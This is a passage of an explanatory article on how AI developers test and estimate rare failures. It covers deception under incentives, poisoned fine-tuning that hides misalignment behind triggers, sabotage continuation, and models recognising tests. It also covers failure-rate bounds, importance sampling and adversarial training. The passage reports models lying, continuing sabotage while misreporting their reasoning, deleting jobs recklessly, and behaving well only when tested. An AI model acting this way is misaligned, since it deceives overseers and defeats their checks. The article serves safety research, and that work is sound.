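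Xu and colleagues also found that related models behaved alike. In the altered tool-use tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 deceived 36.21% of the time and Claude Opus 5 36.04%, and their coding rates were also close. These similar rates are consistent with a shared fault, but they don't prove that the two models fail on the same tasks. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had a quite different profile, so models from one company don't always share their weaknesses.

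### Faults that ordinary tests miss

Earlier research found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Developers can suppress this, for example by mixing the bad examples with good ones. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether these methods remove the bad behaviour or only confine it to certain contexts.

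In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave no harmful answers to a set of ordinary questions. But when the researchers changed a question about someone bored on a road trip so that the person was on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned.

In another experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions. When the researchers asked it to format its answers like code, the rate was 25.0%. It was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code. If 1% of a product's requests asked for that format, a 22.3% failure rate on them would add only about 0.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

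Further training on good examples reduced the fault but didn't eliminate it. After 10,000 such examples, the model still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the code format, about ten times the rate without it.

Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds to the bad training examples an instruction that makes the behaviour seem expected, so that the model is less likely to produce it at other times. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, together with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When later prompts left out the instruction, most of these models rarely or never said they were Hitler, while models trained without inoculation said so 31% of the time. When the prompts included it, the inoculated models said so almost every time. Some did so even when the researchers told them *never* to adopt an unexpected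 character.

These faults were artificial, since the researchers planted the bad examples. The effect was often weaker when models trained on their own outputs, as they do in much commercial training, and the triggers were unrelated to stakes. The experiments make it plausible that a model could have a serious fault that standard tests miss, but they give no particular reason to expect that fault in high-stakes decisions.

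### Evidence that incentives explain only part of it

Many of these scenarios are designed to tempt a model, so they can make misbehaviour look more common and more calculated than it is. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, tried to avoid this in a study of 23 models and 11 simulated workplaces. In each workplace, the model had a chance to do something that people wouldn't approve of, such as failing to send an email that argued against buying computer chips. The researchers typically saw no such behaviour in the first versions of the scenarios and had to change them to have something to study.

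Changing scenarios in this way can produce false conclusions. Suppose researchers write 20 versions of a scenario in which someone threatens to replace the model, and run each version 20 times. If the true rate of misbehaviour is 5% in every version, the worst one will probably still show misbehaviour in at least three runs, or 15%. If they then remove the threat from that version and run it again, the rate will tend to fall back towards 5%, and the threat will seem to have caused the difference. Järviniemi and colleagues guarded against this by testing each change on randomly chosen settings and models.

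They then varied 12 factors independently. Six were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an AI that pursues its own aims, such as a threat to the AI or a conflict between its goals and those of the people around it. The other six included instructions to consult humans and the date of the scenario. From 628,653 runs, the researchers estimated how much each factor multiplies the odds of misbehaviour:

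`odds = baseline odds × m1 × m2 × … × m12`

Strategic factors explained about half of the variation that the 12 factors could account for. The most influential were a goal conflict and an explicit goal in the instructions. UK AISI's summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, puts the effect of each at a factor of roughly 1.5. One such effect would raise a rate of 1% to about 1.5%, and two together would raise it to about 2.2%. By comparison, the inducements in Xu and colleagues' long tasks multiplied Grok 4.5's odds of deception by more than 8,000.

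Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything had only a small effect, and signs of human oversight had an inconsistent effect. This counts against the idea that current models lie by calculation, because an AI that followed the inequality should respond to both. The models may respond more to how a story reads than to what they would gain. But Järviniemi and colleagues mention that their scenarios tended to be subtler about whether an action would work than about the goal conflict. The budget experiment is also evidence for calculation, since GPT-5 stopped lying when a lie couldn't affect the decision.

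More capable models were no more sensitive to strategic factors overall, but they seemed to react more to goal conflicts. That reaction may have an innocent explanation in some cases, since when Claude models failed to send the email about the chips, they were often asking the user to clarify the request first.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* also looked for sabotage in work where it could do great harm. Four Claude models acted as research agents inside an AI company across 297 scenarios. In some, the research threatened the model's own continued operation, which should give a model with aims of its own a reason to interfere. None of the four models started to sabotage the research.

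The testers then had the models take over work in which another model had already begun a sabotage attempt. Mythos Preview actively continued the attempt 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. When the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning contradicted what it told the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know why. A model would rarely inherit such work in practice, so the absence of spontaneous sabotage is more relevant to everyday risk. The continuation results matter more for a company that passes tasks from one model to another.

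Anthropic also argues that models up to Opus 4.6 weren't skilled enough to hide coherent bad aims through very heavy use, so clumsy attempts to do so would have come to light. It puts less weight on this argument for Mythos Preview, because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between earlier releases.

### A better average with more at stake

A model's average behavior can improve while the risk from it grows, as happened with Mythos Preview. It was Anthropic's best-aligned model so far by nearly every measure the company had, but Anthropic also judged that it probably posed "the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model it had released. The company compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs.

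Suppose a new model fails half as often as the old one, but its operators give it work with ten times as much at stake. The expected loss is then five times as large, even if the model's failures are no more common in important decisions than in minor ones. The model's good record contributes to the higher stakes, because people trust it with more. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely, often with broader permissions and less supervision than they had given earlier models.

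The failures that Anthropic saw were also concentrated in difficult tasks. They generally occurred when the model was struggling and took reckless measures to finish. In rare cases, earlier versions also seemed to hide what they had done. All of the severe incidents involved versions that predated some of the most effective training, but Anthropic's staff had used those versions extensively. If people give a model the widest permissions for its hardest tasks, failures caused by difficulty will be concentrated where the stakes are high, whether or not the model has any aims of its own.

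In two other incidents, Mythos Preview deleted large numbers of running computer jobs, apparently by accident. Anthropic's automatic monitor flagged both, but a later filter didn't pass them on for human review. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the filter focused on more strategic kinds of harm. A developer that looks mainly for scheming may miss ordinary mistakes with serious consequences.

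Anthropic has also tested whether its audits can find a fault that appears only in particular situations. In the latest of four exercises, researchers trained a model to put bugs in code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed the fault because the conditions that triggered it never came up, but Anthropic's monitoring of the model's actions detected the harmful behaviour. The audits had succeeded in the three earlier exercises.

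Anthropic concluded overall that the risk from Mythos Preview was "very low, but higher than for previous models". The risk in question is that of autonomous actions that could contribute to much greater harm later, so it can be very low even if the model causes a fair number of smaller accidents.

### When models recognise a test

It would be unwise to assume that a model's honesty is unrelated to the stakes, because most of the experiments that varied incentives found some effect. But the size of the effect differed enormously, and the stakes were invented. No one actually lost $3 million when GPT-5 inflated a score, and it is implausible that a model would be shut down for losing a guessing game.

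Models increasingly notice when a scenario is a test. All four models in UK AISI's sabotage tests could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when the testers asked them to. That doesn't prove they did so unprompted, but some models do remark that they may be in a test without being asked. Järviniemi and colleagues found that a goal conflict in the scenario raised the odds of such remarks from the Claude 4.5 models by up to a factor of two. The features that raise the stakes of a scenario can therefore also reveal that it is a test.

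If a model recognises high-stakes tests more often than low-stakes ones, the results could hide a trend in its misbehaviour or even reverse it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of real low-stakes cases and 10% of real high-stakes ones, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of low-stakes tests and 80% of high-stakes ones, testers will see rates of 2.4% and 2%, and conclude that it is slightly safer when more is at stake. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may misbehave as part of the story.

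Anthropic tried to correct for this by suppressing the activity inside Mythos Preview that represents being in a test. The model then became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions, but its tendency to deceive or seek power changed little. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would reveal a model that behaves well only in tests, and it didn't use the method in its most realistic tests.

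The company relies more on records of real work by its own staff, where there is no test for a model to recognise. These records contain few extreme situations, so they are most informative about ordinary cases, where a model is least likely to fail. *AutoHoney* (2026) describes a compromise in which an automated system plants opportunities for misbehaviour in real codebases instead of artificial ones. A model should find these harder to recognise as tests, but developers can't safely give it a real chance to do irreversible harm, so they will still have to simulate the situations with the highest stakes.

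## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

Even if a model can't tell a test from real use, it may fail so rarely that testers never see it happen. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that because so many people now use language models, behaviour that never appeared during development is likely to become prominent after release. Developers therefore have to estimate the rate of a failure they have never observed.

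### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a model fails each test independently with probability p. It passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This probability falls to 5% when pn is about 3. If the model passes all n tests, developers can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n.

A model that gives 10,000 answers without a failure could still have a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. Developers need 300,000 tests without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in 100,000 decisions, and three billion to show that it fails less than once in a billion. Checking three billion answers at one minute each would take a person 5,700 years. Redwood Research faced this kind of workload on a much smaller scale when it looked for failures by random sampling.

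A model that is good enough can also fall short in testing through bad luck. If its true failure rate is one in a million, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 tests. One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the developers then need about 174,000 more tests without a failure to show a rate below one in 100,000. Even that rate would mean up to 4,000 failures a day in a product that handles 400 million requests a day.

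### How aviation meets its target

Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration sets a target for commercial aviation of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, a rate far too low to confirm by counting failures. A manufacturer would need three billion hours without a catastrophe, which would take a thousand aircraft about 340 years of non-stop flying. Navaie therefore describes the figure as a target for design assurance, which engineers meet by argument.

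For example, suppose a plane crashes only if three systems fail in the same hour, and each system fails once in a thousand hours. Tests lasting several thousand hours can establish each of those rates. If the failures are independent, multiplying the rates gives one crash in a billion hours. But if lightning knocks out all three systems once in a million hours, the failures are not independent, and the true risk is about a thousand times higher than calculated.

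The aviation figure is hard to apply to AI, partly because it is a rate per hour. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) distinguishes the chance of failure per task from the rate of failures per hour. An AI that makes 1,000 decisions an hour would have to fail less than once in a trillion decisions to match the aviation target. A language model also has no obvious equivalent of the three systems, with separate failure rates that engineers could measure and multiply. Navaie argues that no finite set of tests could fully establish the safety of a general-purpose AI, because its possible inputs are effectively unlimited.

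### Forecasting from the riskiest test cases

A language model picks its words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a one-in-a-million chance of complying if asked again. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger deployment.

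They can often calculate this probability without waiting for a failure. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying these gives the chance that it will produce a particular harmful sentence. If p is the elicitation probability, the query's score is:

`ψ = −log(−log p)`

The score rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for the highest scores there is often a roughly straight-line relationship:

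`log(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b`

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that one query in n should exceed:

`ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a`

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. That factor is one half in the example below, so each step halves the number of zeros in the odds.

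| How rare the query is | Chance that it elicits the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| One in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| One in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| One in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| One in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 3 | Forecast |

A thousand tests of this model would almost certainly show no failures, but a deployment with a million queries is forecast to include one that causes a failure about a third of the time. Small risks across many queries can also make a failure nearly certain, even when no single query is likely to cause one.

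Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, some of which extrapolated from 100 queries to 90,000, the figure was 72%.

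However, the average error across those settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high because it makes a model look safer than it is.

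The method also worked fairly well for *system prompts*, the instructions that set a model up for a particular job. The researchers forecast the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question under the riskiest system prompt. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it was 14 points when no prompt in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when developers most need a forecast.

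### Training models to fail predictably

In all of these experiments, the test queries and the later ones came from the same distribution. Even then, a small test can miss a whole type of query. Suppose one query in 100 million makes a model likely to comply when it should refuse. A test of a million queries would probably contain none of these, but ten billion queries after deployment would contain about a hundred. A line fitted to the test scores would reflect only the ordinary queries, so the forecast would be too low.

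In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that this kind of forecast can fail on real prompts. They took toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, and forecast the highest chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

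A different formula might help if the only problem were that the forecast uses a straight line where it needs a curve. But no formula can recover the missing information if a model's behaviour on common prompts is a poor guide to its behaviour on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They repeatedly split a large collection of prompts into a small set that represents testing and a large set that represents use. They forecast the highest scores in the large set from those in the small one, then train the model to make the forecast more accurate.

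A model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance that the model would reveal a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore uses a prompt's training signal only when doing so would lower that prompt's risk.

With this safeguard, training cut the squared forecast error for new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only minimised the risk. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the new method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for reward. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version, designed to change the model as little as possible, cut it by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 groups of prompts. Because these errors are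 squared, the typical error in the three tests fell by factors of about 8, 4 and 2.

These results are promising for models that developers must test repeatedly on small samples. But the training needs a collection of prompts as large as the simulated deployment, and it must include the rare, dangerous kind. In the password experiment, the researchers planted those prompts themselves. Developers can't train the model to fail predictably on a dangerous kind of prompt if they have no example of it.

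The model might also learn to lower its score without becoming safer. In the password experiment, the score covered only the first word or word fragment of a reply, so the model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model and found no leaks after training, compared with 388 before.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

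Testers can also make failures common on purpose and then correct for having done so. This is called *importance sampling*. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, and give each answer a weight that reflects how likely the original model was to produce it. If p(x) is the original model's chance of giving answer x, q(x) is the altered model's chance, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, then:

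`risk = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over answers from the altered model`

Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer to a request once in 10,000 tries, and the altered model gives it half the time. In 500 tries, the original would probably never give it, but the altered model would give it about 250 times. Each of those answers counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 1/5,000, of a failure. Together they count as 0.05 failures in 500 tries, which matches the original model's rate of one in 10,000.

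In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) created their altered models by changing the original models' internal activity while the models generated answers. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate risks of around one in 10,000.

Risks of this size were common in the models the researchers tested. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6% of them. When they made each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74.0% of them. The wording of a request also made a large difference. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for one paraphrase of the same question.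 Nobody had designed the paraphrase to defeat the model's safeguards, so a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence that the risk is low for another.

Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to predict the worst risk among new queries, with good results. But they had randomly split a set of paraphrases, 25 for each request, so nearly every request appeared in both halves in some form. That made the task much easier than predicting the model's response to a new kind of request.

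The altered model also has to fail in the ways that the original does. Suppose half of the original's risk comes from a kind of failure that the alteration doesn't make more common. A few hundred answers will probably contain no example of it, so the estimate will be about half the true risk. For example, an alteration that makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests may not make it more likely to lie about a backup.

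If the altered model never fails, importance sampling has no failures to reweight. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses the method to find rare mistakes in school maths problems. On one type of problem, it estimates an error rate of 0.0328% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a difference that a test with a few hundred problems would miss. But where a model made no mistakes in a million runs, the paper uses the simple count instead, which gives an upper bound of 5.3 in a million. This is higher than 3/n because it uses a stricter confidence level, 99.5%.

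Angell and colleagues' method requires access to a model's internals, which outside testers rarely have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the rate of a rare failure in stages without this access. Testers run a batch of prompts, keep those with the worst results, generate variations whose results are at least as bad, and repeat. If they keep the worst tenth three times, and 20% of the results in the last batch are severe enough to count as failures, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000.

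This approach used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would generate extremely long responses. But a mathematical procedure generated the prompts by stringing words and word fragments together, and the estimates varied substantially between versions of the procedure. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models under fixed conditions and don't show how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

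### Estimating risk from inside the model

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, including Christiano, hope to estimate the chance of a catastrophe without having to find an input that causes one. The center's *Competing with sampling* explains how this could work. Suppose a detector flags an AI's output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating that chance by running the whole system would take about 10^18 samples, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take only about three million in total.

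This is the same reasoning as with the aircraft's three systems, and it fails in the same way if the conditions tend to occur together. A real network would have a far more complicated structure than three independent conditions. The researchers therefore want an algorithm that finds the structure from the network's weights, even if the resulting explanation is as long as the network and too complicated for any human to follow.

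Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* is especially concerned with models that behave well in testing in order to do harm later. Such a model might recognise tests almost perfectly, but it would probably still have a tiny chance of mistaking one for real use and acting harmfully. A harmless model would be even less likely to cause a catastrophe, because catastrophic actions are complex and unlikely to happen by accident. The paper argues that even a rough estimate of the probability of catastrophe could therefore distinguish the two, although ordinary tests would show no failures from either.

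Experiments have given mixed results so far. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested ways to estimate how often small language models would produce a particular rare word or word fragment. One approach searched for inputs that produced it and reweighted them, and another extrapolated from the models' internal activity. Both did better than plain sampling, but the search-based approach did best.

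Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, are less optimistic about the search. For outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, the search often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. They also point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

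Extrapolation from internal activity tended to give estimates that were too high. Parulekar and Liu's method, which moves towards the rare event in stages inside the model, was less biased and usually more accurate. But the older extrapolation method scored better when they penalised underestimates much more than overestimates. Developers might therefore prefer it in a high-stakes setting, where a missed catastrophe could be far worse than the extra work caused by a false alarm.

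More recently, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of simple neural networks with random weights without running them on any input. They start with a description of the possible inputs and calculate how each layer changes their average, their spread and finer features of their distribution. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling needed for the same accuracy.

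The new method's advantage over sampling was greatest for rare events. Sampling N inputs reveals almost nothing about events much rarer than 1/N. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with a similar amount of computation, the new method sometimes came within 30% of the true probability for events a hundred times rarer than 1/N.

However, deployed networks are trained, and training can create the kind of structure that the calculation leaves out. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to watch a network during training and record each new structure as it forms, because it might be impossible to find in the finished weights. The paper says that the centre doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. The work doesn't yet give developers a way to estimate the risk from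 a real language model, but it does show that sampling isn't always the best method.

### Tests that resemble the decisive cases

Each of these estimates applies to a particular mix of cases. Suppose a model passes 300,000 tests, but only 30 of them resemble the high-stakes decisions it will face. The tests indicate that its overall failure rate is at most about one in 100,000, but its failure rate in high-stakes decisions could still be about 10%, because only 30 tests bear on it. Passing a million more routine tests would lower the first figure but not the second.

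Failure rates also differ between users. If a model fails on one legal question in a thousand and one cooking question in a million, a lawyer will face a much higher failure rate than a cook, and an average over all users won't accurately describe the rate for either.

Developers can make tests more representative by using real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take conversations that people had with an earlier model, remove that model's last reply and have the new model write one instead. They use the rate of bad replies as a prediction, which they can check against the new model's actual behaviour after release.

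They compared this method with using deliberately difficult prompts and with assuming that the new model would behave like the old one. When the rate of a bad behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the replayed conversations gave a better estimate than the difficult prompts in all four categories compared, and a better estimate than the old model's rate in 8 of 11. When the rate hardly changed, they gave a better estimate than the difficult prompts in only 2 of 5 categories, and than the old model's rate in only 3 of 9. So the method seems most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one.

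Deployment simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). Real conversations also don't always show which answers mattered most, as with the administrator's question about last night's backup.

Estimating the probability of a rare failure from a model's internals also requires a description of the model's inputs. The Alignment Research Center has worked mostly with simple mathematical distributions, and has only begun to consider how to describe what people actually ask an AI.

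### When the model recognises the test

The 3/n bound assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. Suppose instead that it recognises a share r of the tests and never fails those. It then fails a test with probability (1 − r)p, where p is its failure rate in use. If n tests show no failure, the bound of 3/n applies to (1 − r)p, so the bound on p itself is:

`3 / (n × (1 − r))`

The table shows what 300,000 clean tests would then prove.

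| Share of tests the model recognises | Upper bound on its failure rate in use |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 100 |
| 99.999% | 100% |

If the model recognises 99.9% of the tests, only about 300 of them provide any evidence, and developers would need 300 million clean tests to get back to a bound of one in 100,000. If it recognises every test, no number of clean tests can establish that bound.

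Developers don't know r, the share of tests the model recognises, and they can't infer it from how often the model says it is being tested, since it may notice without saying so. Some evidence suggests that r may be higher for staged emergencies than for routine requests. If only 30 of the tests resemble high-stakes decisions and the model recognises 80% of those, about six useful tests remain. Even if the model passes all six, its failure rate in such decisions could be around 40%.

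More sophisticated estimates can be wrong for the same reason. A model that recognises the test queries may have a very low elicitation probability on all of them, so extrapolating a line fitted to the highest scores will predict little risk in real use. Importance sampling may accurately estimate how often the original model would fail on a test prompt, but if the model recognises that prompt as a test, the estimate does not show how often it would fail on an identical request in real use.

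Replayed conversations should be harder for models to recognise as tests, because real people wrote them for their own purposes. Williams and colleagues developed their method partly because models can generally recognise ordinary evaluations. But replayed conversations, like Anthropic's records of its staff's work, may contain few high-stakes decisions.

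## Training a model against its worst failures

To make rare failures less frequent, rather than only estimate how often they will happen, developers can search for cases in which a model fails badly and train it on them. Researchers call this *adversarial training*. The search can take place in simulation, where a disastrous decision does no harm.

### Learning with catastrophes

In 2016, Christiano described how an agent might learn to avoid a catastrophe that must not happen even once. His example was a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The agent acts in a series of episodes, and each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a *transcript* of what the agent observed and did. A judge can tell whether any transcript is catastrophic, even an invented one, but is too slow to consult during a real episode.

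Christiano measures success by the chance of a catastrophe and by the total reward if none occurs. He keeps the two measures separate, so no amount of reward can make up for a catastrophe.

Training can begin before the agent's first real action, since the judge can label invented transcripts. With unlimited computing power, developers could do the following before each real episode:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and show the judge the transcripts.
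2. If a transcript is catastrophic, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1, retrain the agent and start again.
3. If no transcript is catastrophic, begin the real episode.

This process ends because the agent learns from each catastrophe, and a competent learner needs only a limited number of them to find a policy that avoids them all. By then no environment, including the real one, leads to a catastrophe. The argument doesn't require real cases to resemble earlier ones, so it holds under distribution shift.

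But nobody can search every environment. An agent that sees ten yes-or-no readings can face 1,024 combinations, and one that sees a hundred can face more than 10^30. Christiano therefore suggested replacing the full search with a second AI, the *adversary*, which chooses what the agent observes and tries to lead it into a catastrophe. If the adversary succeeds, both AIs train on the transcript, which counts as a failure for the agent and a success for the adversary. The real episode begins only after the adversary has failed a fixed number of times in a row.

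The guarantee is then lost, because the adversary may have missed something. Unlike a clean run of random tests, its failed attacks don't put an upper limit on the failure rate, because it doesn't choose cases in proportion to how often they occur in use. Christiano later imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. The 25th would take about a year and the 35th about a thousand years, but the real world is much more complex than any training process and could still produce the 35th.

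With a mathematical proof that no input causes a catastrophe, developers would not need to search for inputs that do. However, the proof would need an exact definition of a catastrophe, and developers usually have only a judge's opinion of what counts as one.

### When a catastrophe is the agent's fault

Christiano assumed that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that this is a strong assumption. If the judge looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything, some environment will produce a catastrophe no matter how the agent behaves. For example, a pedestrian could step into the road too late for any car to stop. The adversary could always find a catastrophe, so training would never end.

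Developers could restrict the environments that the adversary may invent, or have the judge assess the agent's decisions as well as the outcome. Christiano already leans towards assessing decisions. He tells the judge to count a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible enough that people could expect it to cope. Shah suspected that this amounts to asking whether the agent's actions would knowably cause something bad. Training would then produce an agent that doesn't knowingly cause catastrophes, but a catastrophe could still happen.

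That weaker aim suits honesty, since an honest AI can still be mistaken. But to tell a lie from a mistake, the judge has to know what the AI believed, and the transcript may not show it.

### Redwood's injury filter

In 2022, Redwood Research tried adversarial training on a task that Christiano had proposed. The system reads three sentences of a story and adds one more, in which no character may be injured. One language model generates sentences and another, the *classifier*, rejects those that seem to contain an injury. An injury that the classifier lets through counts as a catastrophe.

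Ziegler and colleagues first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples based on fan fiction. They made it so cautious that it rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but readers liked the remaining sentences about as much as unfiltered ones. The researchers then attacked the classifier in three ways, retraining it after each:

- Contractors wrote passages by hand that contained an injury but that the classifier scored as safe.
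- GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the versions that still fooled the classifier.
- Contractors rewrote passages using a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

Finding one failure of the original classifier by random sampling would have required labelling about 30,000 examples and cost about $10,000. A contractor with the tool could find one in 13 minutes, for about $8. Most of the saving came from searching for failures deliberately, since contractors without the tool needed only 20 minutes.

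After adversarial training, contractors needed 26 minutes to find a failure with the tool and 44 minutes without it. The classifier had become harder to fool, but one person using the tool could still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day.

On ordinary story passages, Redwood estimated a failure rate of 0.003% before adversarial training and 0.002% after. This difference is probably noise. Of 100,033 ordinary examples, 2,447 contained an injury, and every version of the classifier missed two or three of those.

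The final classifier resisted most attacks aimed at earlier versions, and attacks aimed at the final version worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. So the training had apparently fixed some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

A few months later, the Redwood team wrote that its first account had been too positive and that it regretted giving a misleading impression. The team had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. But random sampling still found failures, and people could construct some that were blatant. One researcher, using the tool, took about 40 minutes to write a continuation in which a man's eyes exploded and he died instantly. The classifier gave this continuation a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

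The team thought its training choices could explain the disappointing results. It had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tools, which let contractors reuse the same tricks.

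The classifier was also too small to learn much from the examples it had. With an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it classified more than 99% of a separate set of tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although most described injuries. The team therefore didn't conclude from the experiment that adversarial training can't work.

### Incompetence and competence

Redwood's classifier could fail simply because it didn't understand that a passage described an injury. A larger model would make fewer of these mistakes, but the improvement wouldn't teach researchers much about alignment.

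The catastrophes that most worried the Redwood team require skill. For example, an AI might hack into the datacentre it runs in and feed its operators false data so that everything looks normal. It is very unlikely to do this by accident, and a model that can do it can also refrain. So training would have to change what the model chooses to do, but not teach it anything new about the world. The team considered this one of the main reasons for optimism about alignment.

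To study such failures, the team suggested counting only vividly described injuries and training the model that writes the sentences. A very weak model would rarely describe an injury vividly, so a model that did would probably understand enough to learn not to.

Lying also requires competence. An AI that reports a failed backup as successful because it misread the log may need better training in reading logs, but an AI that knows the backup failed can already give the right answer. Developers might therefore be able to make lies much rarer than mistakes. However, a skilled liar can choose to lie only when it expects nobody to check, which makes its lies harder to find.

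Redwood's classifier made ordinary mistakes and wasn't waiting for an opportunity to do harm. Christiano recognised that this made the experiment less useful, but he thought it reduced the value by a factor of something like two rather than a hundred.

### Triggers that an adversary cannot produce

An adversary may fail to provoke bad behaviour because it can't produce the triggering input. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* discusses an example involving RSA-2048, a 617-digit number with two prime factors that nobody has published. Suppose an AI misbehaves only when it sees those factors. The AI can check them by multiplying them together, but an adversary would have to find them first. If someone later publishes them, the AI could misbehave despite having passed every test.

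More ordinary triggers can cause the same difficulty. For example, an AI could wait to misbehave until it sees a valid Bitcoin ledger long enough to show that the year is 2030. An adversary would find such a ledger very hard to fake.

In *relaxed adversarial training*, the adversary can describe a situation without having to create it. It might propose "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and an overseer would estimate how the model would behave. Christiano wants it to be easy for the adversary to find a situation in which a bad model misbehaves, and easy for a good model to behave acceptably in every situation the adversary is allowed to describe. The adversary therefore can't propose "inputs that would make the AI want to kill everyone", because even a good model would, by definition, fail on those inputs.

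Hubinger also takes into account how likely each situation is:

`risk ≈ P(situation arises in use) × P(model behaves unacceptably if it arises)`

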